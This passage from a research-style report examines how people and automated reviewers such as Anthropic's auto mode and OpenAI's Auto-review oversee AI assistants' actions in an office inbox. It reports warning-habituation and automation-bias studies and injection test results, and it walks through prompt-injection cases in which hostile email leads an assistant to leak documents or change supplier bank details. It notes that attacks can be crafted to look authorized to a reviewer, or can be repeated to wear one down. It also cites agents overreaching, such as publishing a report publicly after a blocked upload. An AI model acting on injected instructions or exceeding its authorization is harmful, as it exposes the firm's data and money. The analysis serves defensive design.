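Warnings had another drawback. Many people who saw a reminder or an alert and still missed the attack said afterward that they trusted AI systems more. Some took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them.

### Rare attacks succeed more often

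*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) reports the most relevant experiment on rarity. Participants did simulated clerical work with emails containing sensitive personal information. Each person handled 300 emails, of which 1, 5 or 20 percent (3, 15 or 60) were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 percent rate, and accuracy fell faster as attacks became rarer. Because every group handled the same number of emails, a difference in workload can't easily explain these results.

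Sawyer and Hancock point out that this creates a "prevalence paradox" for security software, because a filter that removes most attacks makes the reviewer worse at catching the few that remain. In a made-up example, ten fraudulent requests reach the office manager in a year and she catches nine. A filter then stops half of them before they reach her. If her catch rate drops from 90 to 70 percent because fraud has become unfamiliar, she misses an average of 1.5 of the remaining five, up from one before the filter. A filter that stopped nine of the ten would still leave her better off, since she could miss at most one.

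A small firm might see fraudulent bank details once in several years, far below 1 percent of the requests its assistant makes. But changes of bank details are also rare, and fraud makes up a larger share of them than of all requests. Grouping these changes separately from meeting confirmations might therefore help the office manager keep fraud in mind, although Sawyer and Hancock didn't test this. A phone call about every change is more dependable, because she doesn't have to recognize which one is suspicious.

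### The same warning every day

People quickly get used to repeated warnings. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply after the second exposure and kept falling with further ones. It fell less for polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance.

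Less brain activity doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions, because someone may recognize a familiar warning at a glance and still obey it. Several of the same researchers later measured decisions in a three-week field experiment. They asked students to install and rank three Android apps each weekday, but never to install an app that asked for permission to do certain things, such as delete their photos or charge purchases to their credit card. The 102 students in the analysis saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average.

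At the start, the students rejected 87 percent of the apps with forbidden permissions. After three weeks, the group whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55 percent, and the group whose warnings changed appearance rejected 76 percent.

More than a third of the warnings contained a forbidden permission, so rarity is a poor explanation for the decline. Students may have learned that breaking the rule had no bad consequences, but it had none in either group, and the changing warnings still worked better. Of the studies here, this one is the strongest evidence that repetition itself does harm. It also suggests that a few prompts a day can do this harm if they look alike and continue for weeks.

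The students' attention partly recovered after a day or more without warnings. Reviewers will therefore probably handle important decisions better early in the day than at the end of a long queue, although nobody in this experiment reviewed an agent's actions.

### Deferring to advice that is wrong

Research on automation bias began in aviation, and some of the clearest measurements come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

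| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped here, though the most experienced readers still got more than half of those cases wrong. It may have helped because it was experience with the kind of judgment they had to make. The technical professionals in *Are You Sure?* knew about software, which is a different skill from noticing that an agent has been working for somebody else. If so, someone who has dealt with the supplier for years should review better than the firm's IT specialist.

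*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomized trial, tested doctors' deference to a language model. In the trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI critically, diagnosed six fictional cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70 percent of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

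Doctors who got only sound advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9 percent on average, and those who got some flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. The averages include the three cases where both groups got good advice, so the effect on the flawed cases was probably larger. But the trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may exist because the second group got less help, not because bad advice misled them.

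In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. In randomized experiments, participants answered difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with a language model. One version of the model always argued for the right answer, and another always argued for the wrong one.

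When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned to tell the helpful model from the unhelpful one, following the first 67 percent of the time and the second 21 percent. Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong still persuaded them 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the one that was always right. Trust began high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. The questions were hard enough that people in an earlier test did no better than guessing, so participants had little knowledge with which to judge the model's answers.

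People reviewing office work often get no sign that they have missed an error. If the assistant wrongly tells a client that a date is unavailable, the client may simply book elsewhere. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people overseeing a coding agent. Participants readily spotted faulty work when a check visibly failed, but often missed defects that passed the checks, and remained highly confident. A changed account number also produces no error message. In the researchers' earlier interviews, one person said they examined an AI system's work at first but became "mindless" once it was doing well.

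Not every study finds that people copy what a model gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in real clinics, which found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors with and without the chatbot's help in diagnosis, tests, treatment or other areas. That is good evidence against wholesale copying in ordinary practice. It doesn't show how often the doctors would have caught a serious error by the chatbot, because the trial didn't plant mistakes.

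### How much of this applies to an inbox

None of these experiments followed office workers as they approved a real AI assistant's emails and payments for months, so the catch rates they report could be higher or lower than those workers would achieve.

| What people reviewed | How common harmful or wrong items were | Main difference from reviewing an inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Coding commands, in Anthropic's experiment | One per session | Commands are harder to read, and nothing of the tester's was at risk |
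| Agents' work, in the *Are You Sure?* study | One attack in every task | People reported what they noticed and had no action to refuse |
| Clerical email, in Sawyer and Hancock's experiment | 1, 5 or 20 percent | No AI assistant proposed the actions |
| App permissions, in the three-week field experiment | More than a third | People had a written list of what to refuse |
| Mammograms, in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment | 12 of the last 40 | People judged a recommendation, not an action |
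| Agents' requests, in Hossain and colleagues' experiment | Half | People expected to judge requests and met harmful ones constantly |

People in studies where harm was common had more practice at spotting it than an office manager will get, so those studies probably overstate how much she would catch. For example, Hossain and colleagues' reviewers caught 45 percent even with a conventional prompt, about three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The two studies also differ in tasks, prompts and participants, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the rarity of harm.

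The office manager has some advantages over the testers. She knows her own instructions and can phone the supplier, while the testers were new to their tasks. She can also understand "send the staff contact list to this address" more easily than a line of code.

The patterns in these studies should apply to the review of agents' actions better than the percentages do. Habituation appears in both brain activity and decisions about warnings. The effect of rarity appeared in a task much like office email, and people deferred to wrong advice in both medicine and general reasoning. But the table's figures, such as 13.6 percent, shouldn't be used to predict what share of harmful requests a firm's staff will catch, because the actual share could be much higher or lower.

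### Remedies, and how good the evidence is

The three-week experiment and the falling catch rate in Anthropic's sessions both suggest that software should ask people to review fewer requests. Removing harmless requests also helps by making harmful ones less rare among those that remain. If 2 of 200 requests are harmful and the software stops asking about 150 safe ones, the harmful share rises from 1 to 4 percent.

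None of these studies directly tested whether showing people fewer prompts improves their review, and the closest result is discouraging. In Yan's study, standing rules reduced the number of prompts, but people approved a larger share of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Much depends on which prompts are removed. The best ones to remove are for actions that the office manager can easily reverse, or that the assistant shouldn't be able to take at all.

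**Varied warnings.** The 21-point difference after three weeks is large and comes from real decisions on people's own phones. Acceptance of forbidden permissions still rose under the changing design, so varying the warnings slows habituation but doesn't stop it. An approval screen could change its layout or color from time to time, but it should always show the recipient and the account number in full. Changing the appearance gives a reviewer no new information, so it can't help her detect a fraud that looks genuine.

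In *Are You Sure?*, people noticed attacks nearly three times as often with an interrupting alert as with a single disclaimer, and the improvement was greatest when they could easily check the result. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to check. Hossain and colleagues, citing Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), warn that a summary people can't verify can lead them to rely on it too much.

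An interruption about the supplier's email should therefore give her a way to check it. The approval screen could show the phone number already on file and include a field for the name of the person who called it. These alerts are best kept for a few types of action, because she will get used to one that interrupts her twenty times a day, as she would to any other prompt.

**Training** has the most evidence from real workplaces, and most of that evidence is disappointing. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* describes an eight-month randomized experiment with more than 19,500 employees of the university's health system. Researchers sent ten different phishing campaigns, compared two types of training, and found that training as companies now provide it does little to reduce the risk. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of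 AI training and still scored lower when the AI's advice contained errors.

Short-term effects can be larger. CREST's *Psychological manipulation* reports that 17 percent of people who had received information about recognizing scams installed a stranger's software, compared with 40 percent of those who had not. For handing over their office keys, the figures were 37 and 59 percent. The improvement disappeared when more time passed between the information and the scam. A reminder just before a risky decision may therefore be more effective than an annual course.

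Li, Dai and colleagues favor letting people experience a simulated attack. More than 90 percent of participants who had a reminder or an alert and noticed an attack said they would be more careful in future. These participants had already done best, and the researchers didn't test whether anyone's later behavior changed.

**Feedback on past decisions** seems more promising than general advice to be careful, because participants in Jones and colleagues' study learned which model to distrust only when they found out whether it had been right. They found out within minutes. An office manager who approves a false account number may hear nothing until the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid, and by then she may not remember the request. A firm could give her faster feedback by adding harmless test requests to the queue and telling her immediately when she approves one she should have refused.

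## Automated reviewers in place of people

Some vendors now let a model answer approval requests instead of the user. Fatigue doesn't affect a model, and in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, an automated reviewer blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic calls its version auto mode and is making it the default in most of its Claude apps, so an office manager may already be using it without having chosen to.

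### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in Claude Code, and the fullest description of it covers that product. Auto mode has two checks, one on what the assistant reads and one on what it is about to do.

The first check scans files, web pages and other tool results for attempts to hijack the model. When it finds one, it adds a warning to the assistant's context and then delivers the text. This is weaker than quarantine, since the assistant still reads the text.

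The second check begins with ordinary software. Anthropic's current rules let most reading, and most edits in the user's working folder, go ahead without review. The user's own rules settle many other actions. The rest go to the reviewing model, which receives the user's messages and standing instructions, along with the assistant's tool calls. It doesn't receive the assistant's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. It also doesn't receive the emails or files the assistant has read, so a hostile message can't reach it directly.

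The reviewer works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. The second reasons through whatever the first one blocked. In Anthropic's March tests on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4 percent. But the second stage also released some actions it should have stopped, which raised the miss rate on 52 real cases of overreach from 6.6 to 17 percent.

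A reviewer built this way should handle the stranger's invitation well. Suppose the office manager asks what meetings she has this week, and the assistant tries to send a document to an unfamiliar address. The reviewer can recognize the problem without reading the invitation, because her question didn't authorize sending anything. It should also help with the colleague's to-do list, since it treats whatever the assistant chose to do on its own as unauthorized. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the closest matching name. The reviewer is meant to block that, because the job might have been somebody else's.

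The supplier's email would probably get past the reviewer. If she says "update the supplier's record from their latest email," the reviewer receives a clear request and a tool call that matches it. It can't detect that the account number came from a stranger.

### Refusals and handing back control

Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve some actions. In Claude Code, these include sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself, and a firm can add its own prohibitions. For the browser version, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits purchases, permanent deletion of emails and files, and "completing instructions from emails or web content" in every mode.

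A firm that needs certainty should still use a rule that ordinary software enforces. Anthropic advises this for anything that must never run, because such a rule blocks the action before it reaches the reviewer. Limits that a user states in conversation are less dependable. If a user says "wait until I review," the reviewer blocks the actions this covers, even those it would normally allow, but it has to reread the conversation each time to find the instruction. If the software condenses the conversation and drops that message, the limit can disappear, as Summer Yue's instruction reportedly did.

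When the reviewer blocks something, the assistant looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when that failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person. Users can't change these thresholds, and auto mode resumes once the person approves the blocked action. In the office apps, Claude also goes back to asking about each step after repeated blocks. The thresholds suit a programmer whose assistant keeps hitting false alarms. They seem high for an inbox, because a single blocked attempt to send a document to a stranger may mean that a message has misled the assistant. Claude Code notifies the user of blocked actions, and the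 office manager should look into any that she can't trace to her own request.

If nobody is there to answer during overnight work, Claude Code refuses the action and keeps working, so the person who reads the results in the morning may not realize that a step is missing.

### From coding to email and calendars

Auto mode began as a preview for programmers on 24 March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It became the default in Claude Code for individual and Team plans in August. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Enterprise plans mostly still start in manual mode, and people who last chose manual mode in an app keep it there.

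The change matters more for an inbox because Claude can now send mail. 9to5Google reported the new ability in August and noted that a reply could be sent without the user seeing it. An earlier version of Anthropic's help page said that Claude would ask before each send by default. The current version, *Use Google Workspace connectors*, says this only about use outside auto mode. In auto mode, Claude can send and forward email, share files, delete calendar events and answer invitations without asking, unless the automated check flags the action or the firm requires approval.

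What happens also depends on the permission the user has set for each tool. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, a guide to the version of Claude for office tasks, gives these combinations:

| Permission for the tool | In manual mode | In auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs without the automated check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive |
| Needs approval | Asks the user | Runs, unless the automated check flags it |
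| Always ask | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Blocked | Refuses | Refuses |

An office manager could easily assume that "Needs approval" means a person's approval, when it can now mean a model's. If she once clicked "Always allow" for sending email just to stop the prompts, she could also easily miss that her messages may now go out without any review.

"Always ask" is the setting she wants for sending mail and sharing files, though Anthropic is still introducing it, so some accounts don't have it yet. It applies only to the tool she sets it for, and clicking "Always allow" later, even on her phone, overrides it.

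Firms on Team and Enterprise plans have more control, because an administrator can remove auto mode. By default, Anthropic also stops members of these plans from permanently allowing connector tools that make changes, so they have to approve those tools for each task. A firm should test whether auto mode still requires this approval before relying on it.

The default is looser than the advice in Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, which recommends manual mode when mistakes would be hard to undo, such as when sending messages. Anthropic also advises against scheduling tasks that send messages. An assistant that answers routine email does this kind of work.

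### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer called Auto-review. Codex can act freely inside a sandbox, which is a restricted environment. When it requests permission to act outside the sandbox, a separate agent judges the request by the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. Auto-review replaces the human reviewer but doesn't change the sandbox's limits.

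ChatGPT kept a human approval step for sending email. TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, from June, reports that the journalist could read the exact message before clicking "Allow." Gemini replied to the same journalist that it couldn't send email directly. A chatbot's description of its own abilities is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with Google's earlier promise to ask users to confirm more sensitive actions.

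There is less evidence on Microsoft, since its sample policy for developers contains little about how Microsoft's own office assistant treats email. Anthropic therefore seems to have gone furthest in letting a model approve outgoing mail, but any of these products may have changed since the summer, so a buyer should check.

### What the test results measure

Anthropic ran or commissioned all the main tests of auto mode, and they all concern Claude Code.

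The best-known result is that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, wrote 72 scenarios in which hostile content was designed to cause serious harm, such as fraud or a data leak, and ran each one ten times. This result measures the model and the reviewer together, but the model resisted nearly every attack without the reviewer, which left the reviewer almost nothing to stop. With auto mode off, an average of 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded, or about two in 2,160 if each of the three models faced all 720.

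In the same test, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 percent of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83 percent with Auto-review. So a reviewer can stop most of the attacks that get past a weaker model, though 42 of 720 still worked. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures, and the test left out both companies' own browser safeguards.

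The attackers also couldn't adapt their messages, which they had optimized against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email test showed that success rates can rise sharply once an attacker revises its messages, so the zero success rate is weaker evidence about what a determined criminal could do.

In a second, more direct test of the reviewer, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of them to improve the reviewer, and its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. That total includes the attacks Anthropic had studied, so the results on a set it never saw are better evidence. On that set, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed and missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught. Apollo designed the attacks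 to find weaknesses, so 7 percent is not the share of dangerous actions that would get through in ordinary use.

The third figure comes from real sessions that Anthropic took in May and June 2026. Its safety systems had already flagged these sessions, and the users had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for how much harm an action did and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions and 6.3 percent of manually approved ones.

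This comparison is encouraging, but people weren't randomly assigned to a mode. Programmers may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in all sessions. The results also don't cover agents handling supplier invoices or calendar invitations.

### The case that people are indispensable

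Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that models can't replace people in reviewing agents' actions. They reviewed 59 papers and 21 agent products as of April 2026. Their main reasons are that users' requests are imprecise, that some of what matters is known only to the user, and that a reviewing model can itself be misled. They add that a person's direct statement of what she wants is more reliable than a model's guess. None of the 21 products relied on a model to check actions against the user's request, which they take as evidence that the industry agrees.

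The last point is now weaker. Auto mode checks actions against the user's messages, which closely matches the method that Wang and colleagues found in no product. Anthropic had released a preview of auto mode in March, so their count may have been out of date when they made it. Auto mode still has user rules and returns to a person after repeated blocks, so it doesn't rely on a model alone, but it lets a model approve most of what a person used to approve. Adoption was always weak evidence anyway. Companies may have kept people in the loop out of caution, and may now be removing them because users dislike prompts.

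Their point about imprecise requests has held up much better. An instruction such as "read the file and follow its instructions" can accidentally authorize an attacker, and OpenAI warns its users against prompts like "Check my email and handle everything." Anthropic's figures also support this. When its reviewer missed real overreach, it had usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it accepted a user's request to "clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite earlier work. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

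These tests used 52 cases and an older reviewing model, so the rate may have improved. Anthropic now also requires users to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous before they can clear a block, and their approval normally covers only that action. This makes the reviewer safer by requiring a more precise statement from a person, which is roughly what Wang and colleagues want.

The claim about knowledge that only the user has is the hardest to answer. If the office manager has privately decided to stop working with a client, no model, however good, can learn this from a request to "confirm this week's meetings," because the information isn't there. But that doesn't mean she must approve every confirmation. She could mention the client when she sets up the task, or the assistant could ask her before it starts. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest software that looks for ambiguities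 in a request in advance. Their argument shows that the information has to come from her, but not when she should give it.

They describe misleading the reviewer as a circular problem, in which one model guards another and the same attack could defeat both. The successful attacks on Codex and the 7 percent miss rate show that reviewers can fail. But the problem is only fully circular if both models read the same hostile text, and auto mode keeps that text from its reviewer. An attacker therefore has to mislead the assistant into making a request that also looks legitimate to the reviewer when compared with the user's own words. This is harder but still possible, and it is easiest when those words are vague.

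The remaining premise, that direct statements are more reliable, holds for a rule such as "never send mail outside our domain" but is doubtful for approval prompts. Wang and colleagues themselves call tired users "OK-button machines," and a reflexive click is weak evidence of what they want. They answer that designers should improve the prompts, as they did with browser security warnings, before giving up on people. That may work, but Wang and colleagues haven't yet tested their proposals on users.

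### Who has agreed, and who answers for it

An automated reviewer's approval is a judgment that an action fits what the user asked for. It can't create permission, just as an agent can't give itself authority by claiming to have it. Permission has to come from the user's request and from her decision to let a model decide what the request leaves open.

If the office manager has read about auto mode, switched it on for meeting changes and set "Always ask" for everything that leaves the firm, she has made a decision with limits, similar to the waiver a patient gives when she lets a doctor decide. She has decided almost nothing if she just opened the app one morning and found it in a new default mode. Claude Code shows a notice of the change the first time this happens, but doesn't ask her to agree to it.

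Either way, Anthropic holds her responsible, since it tells users that they answer for everything Claude does on their behalf, including messages it sends and tasks that run while they are away. That is fair only to the extent that she had the knowledge and control that Sterz and colleagues require. She couldn't have stopped an email that auto mode approved at two in the morning, but she could have chosen different settings the day before, so her responsibility is mostly for the settings. A firm should make one person responsible for them and give that person time to understand the table of permissions.

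She also needs a way to see what the reviewer allowed. Michael and Roesner complained that users could barely see or control such reviewers. A list of blocked actions only partly fixes this, because the mistakes that matter most are the actions the reviewer wrongly allowed. Team and Enterprise owners can send records of tool calls and approval decisions to their own monitoring software, although Anthropic says these don't replace audit logs kept for compliance. A small firm without such software can at least read the assistant's sent mail.

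### Safety and preference

Many disagreements about automated reviewers confuse whether an action is dangerous with whether the user wants it. A model may well be the better judge of danger, since it can compare addresses character by character and notice that a command would delete thousands of messages. But only the user can settle questions of preference, such as whether she wants to meet someone on Thursday.

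| Proposed action | What a reviewing model can judge | What the office manager has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the stranger's invitation | Whether the reply reveals anything private | Whether she wants the meeting |
| Send the stranger the document | Whether she ever authorized this recipient | Whether he should have it |
| Cancel the cleaning contract | Whether her request covered a cancellation | Whether the firm still wants the cleaners |
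| Send clients the new price list | Whether the addresses belong to clients | Whether the prices are final |

Anthropic's study of real sessions graded harm and the user's wishes on separate scales, but its headline figures count only serious harm. These tests were not built to detect, for example, an assistant accepting forty meetings that its user would have declined. The evidence that auto mode is safer than manual approval therefore doesn't show that it does what people want.

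Fewer safety prompts could leave her more time for questions about what she wants. Wang and colleagues cite research in which agents that could ask for clarification performed up to 74 percent better than agents that couldn't. But auto mode in Claude Code currently encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. That may suit a programmer who can undo an edit, but an assistant that writes to clients should ask more often.

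How dangerous it is to share a document depends partly on what the firm has decided. A client list, for example, might be public in one firm and confidential in another. Whether the new bank details are genuine is a question of fact, and checking them still requires the phone call.

A model's refusal should therefore carry more weight than its approval. The office manager can send a wrongly blocked email herself in a minute, but a wrongly approved one gives the stranger the document. For outgoing mail, it would be best to have the model screen each message first and the office manager decide on those that pass. Claude's settings don't offer this for connected accounts. When she chooses "Always ask," her answer replaces the automated check, so she has to choose between the model, which is better at spotting danger, and her own review, since she knows what she wants.

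## Setting up and testing oversight for one inbox

Whether the office manager can rely on her own review depends on how many requests she gets and how few of them are harmful. Nobody seems to have published those numbers for a mailbox like hers, so this example starts from assumptions, which she can replace with her own figures:

- The mailbox receives 200 items a day, 250 days a year.
- One item in 1,000 is hostile.
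- One hostile item in ten diverts the assistant, which then proposes one harmful action.
- The assistant makes 40 approval requests a day.

On these assumptions, she receives 50,000 items a year. Fifty are hostile, and five lead to a harmful proposal. She has to spot those five, about one every ten working weeks, among 10,000 approval requests.

The one-in-ten rate depends heavily on the model. Attack success rates in recent tests ranged from zero to more than 25 percent, which would give her between zero and about 12 harmful proposals a year. The count also leaves out overreach, which can happen without an attacker and could easily be more common.

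### Harm and time with a gate alone

Anthropic's testers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, and people using the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment caught 75.8 percent of harmful requests. The harm she lets through each year would be:

- at 13.6 percent: 5 × (1 − 0.136) = 4.3 harmful actions
- at 75.8 percent: 5 × (1 − 0.758) = 1.2 harmful actions

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with a conventional prompt and 33.2 seconds with the best screen. At 40 requests a day, that comes to about 11 minutes with the conventional prompt and 22 minutes with the best screen.

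Both catch rates come from other settings, so they give a range to plan for, not a prediction of how she will do. Harmful requests were also far more common in both experiments than the one in 2,000 she would face. The 16.3 seconds shouldn't be paired with the 13.6 percent, because people who took that long with the conventional prompt caught 45 percent. At that rate, 2.75 harmful actions a year would get through.

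Going by Hossain and colleagues' results alone, switching from the conventional prompt to the best screen would prevent about 1.5 harmful actions a year and add 47 hours of reading, or about 30 hours per action prevented.

The best screen may also do worse in practice, because the volunteers always saw a correct statement of what the request would do, whereas real software has to infer it. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' software detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations, so about one in nine would have reached a reviewer without the crucial fact.

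False refusals are a bigger practical problem. At the best screen's rate of 14.2 percent, she would refuse about 1,400 legitimate requests a year to stop fewer than four harmful ones. She would probably become less strict within weeks, and her catch rate would fall too.

### From forty requests a day to six

Suppose her 40 daily requests are 18 meeting replies to people she knows, 10 requests to file messages, 6 that come from strangers' mail, and 6 others, mostly messages and documents going to outsiders. The meeting replies could wait in a veto window, and the filing could go ahead with an option to undo it. The assistant wouldn't read strangers' mail until she passed it on. Only 6 requests a day, or 1,500 a year, would then reach the gate.

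| Arrangement | Harmful requests at the gate each year | Let through at 13.6% | Let through at 75.8% | Daily review at 16.3 seconds | Daily review at 33.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 requests a day | 5 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 10.9 min | 22.1 min |
| 6 a day, quarantine stops no harmful proposals | 5 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 min | 3.3 min |
| 6 a day, quarantine stops three | 2 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.6 min | 3.3 min |

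Fewer requests save time, but they reduce harm only if quarantine keeps hostile messages from the assistant or if she reviews the remaining requests better. She might review them better because one in 300 or one in 750 would be harmful, instead of one in 2,000. But less fatigue alone would not be enough, since Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

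The last row assumes that three of the five harmful proposals would have come from strangers' mail and that the other two still reach the gate. If one of those two were a meeting reply, it would go out at the end of the veto window unless she noticed it. She also has to look at the 28 deferred items each day, which would add a little over two minutes at five seconds each.

Cutting her requests from 40 a day to 6 is ambitious. Kolluri and colleagues' best result, with GPT-5, was a cut of about the same proportion. Their cut with o4-mini would leave her with about 16 requests a day.

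A simulation also gives some theoretical support for asking less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one. The reviewer let through 57 percent of the dangerous actions when every action was sent for review, but 42 percent got through when only 64 percent of actions were sent. The result depends on the assumption that people tire in this way, and Turan hasn't yet tested it on people.

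### What each mechanism adds

| Mechanism | What it stops | What it misses | Cost | What silence means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | Any held action that the reviewer refuses | Harm she approves, and actions that can go around the gate | Interruptions and false refusals | The action doesn't happen |
| Message quarantine | The assistant's reading of held items | Fraud from a known supplier's own account | Slower help with genuine new contacts | The assistant never reads the item |
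| Model quarantine | Hostile text reaching the model that plans | False facts, such as a wrong account number | Some legitimate tasks fail, and the vendor has to build it | A blocked action stays blocked |
| Deferral as a draft | Messages going out before she has seen them | Mistakes in drafts she sends without reading | A backlog of drafts | Nobody receives the message |
| Deferral with a veto or undo | Mistakes that someone notices in time | Anything an outsider has already read or acted on | Regular checking | The action goes ahead or stands |

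Of the options here, only a veto window results in the message being sent when the reviewer is absent. None of the mechanisms in the table replaces the phone call to the supplier.

### Why repeated requests need a limit

The calculation so far allows for only one harmful request from each diverted assistant, but an assistant may try again in another form after a refusal. It might first ask to change the supplier's account number, then to create a new supplier record, then to send the new details to a colleague who makes the payments.

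If the reviewer misses a harmful request with probability *m*, and each decision is independent, the chance that at least one of *n* harmful requests gets through is:

1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*

A careful reviewer who misses one in ten harmful requests has a 65 percent chance of approving at least one if ten arrive, since 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

| Miss rate | 1 request | 2 requests | 3 requests | 10 requests |
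|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 27% | 65% |
| 24.2% (best screen) | 24% | 43% | 56% | 94% |
| 86.4% (Anthropic's testers) | 86% | 98% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

If each of the five diverted assistants asked ten times, the best screen would let about 4.7 of the five attacks through each year instead of 1.2. The 4.7 is calculated as if each decision were independent, but real decisions aren't. The office manager may recognize the second request because she refused the first, but it would be unwise to count on that, since repeated requests may instead wear her down.

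*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, November 2026) simulated approval limits, fixed rules and human review. The reviewers were simulated too. An attacker fully controlled an agent with 12 tools and 13 kinds of task, and could flood the reviewer with requests. A fresh reviewer caught 90 percent of harmful requests, and this rate fell with workload and with each earlier request. The approval limit made the software refuse all further requests after a set number in one task.

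| Protection | Limit on requests per task | Runs with a severe action | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review only | None | 100% | 99.5% |
| Human review only | 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| Human review only | 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| Human review only | 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| Human review only | 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% |
| Fixed rules only | No review | 0% | 98% |
| Fixed rules and human review | None | 0% | 96.9% |
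| Fixed rules and human review | 1 | 0% | 96.4% |

Unlimited review failed mainly because small chances of a miss add up. When Aljumaily and colleagues assumed that reviewers never tired, 92.6 percent of runs still ended in a severe action.

The fixed rules limited the agent to the actions its user's task required. Their perfect score is partly a result of the test's design, since the rules and the scoring used the same list of authorized actions. The researchers also ran the rules without reviewers on two small open models, and 1.3 percent of attacks succeeded with one model and 7.7 percent with the other.

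The attacks that got past the rules used permitted actions with false content, such as an authorized report containing a false statement. In the simulation, at least one such attack succeeded in 23.1 percent of runs. Human review of actions that followed outside content cut this to 8.7 percent. Reviewers are therefore most useful when an action is allowed but its content, such as an account number, may be wrong.

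A limit of two requests per task seems reasonable for the office manager, because in the simulation a limit of one stopped noticeably more ordinary work when review was the only protection. The software should also refuse anything else that comes from an email once she has refused one request from it, until she restarts the task herself.

A daily limit, by contrast, protects her attention. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), recommends setting a maximum review load for each person. When requests exceed that load, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in another reviewer. It should never approve requests automatically to clear the queue.

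### Settings for the three items

The assistant should have no permission to change supplier records. It can read the email about the supplier's new bank details, compare the account numbers and add "phone the supplier on the number we have on file" to the office manager's tasks. After the call, she enters the new number herself and a second person checks it.

An approval gate would be a reasonable alternative, but it would save little time here. If the firm changes bank details six times a year and each change takes five minutes to enter, automating the job saves half an hour a year.

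Her calendar should automatically add only invitations from known senders, and the assistant should not see a stranger's email or invitation until she passes it on. If she wants the meeting, the assistant can draft a reply. The session that handles the invitation should have no access to the shared drive. She should approve sending the document separately, with the full address and the file shown on the screen.

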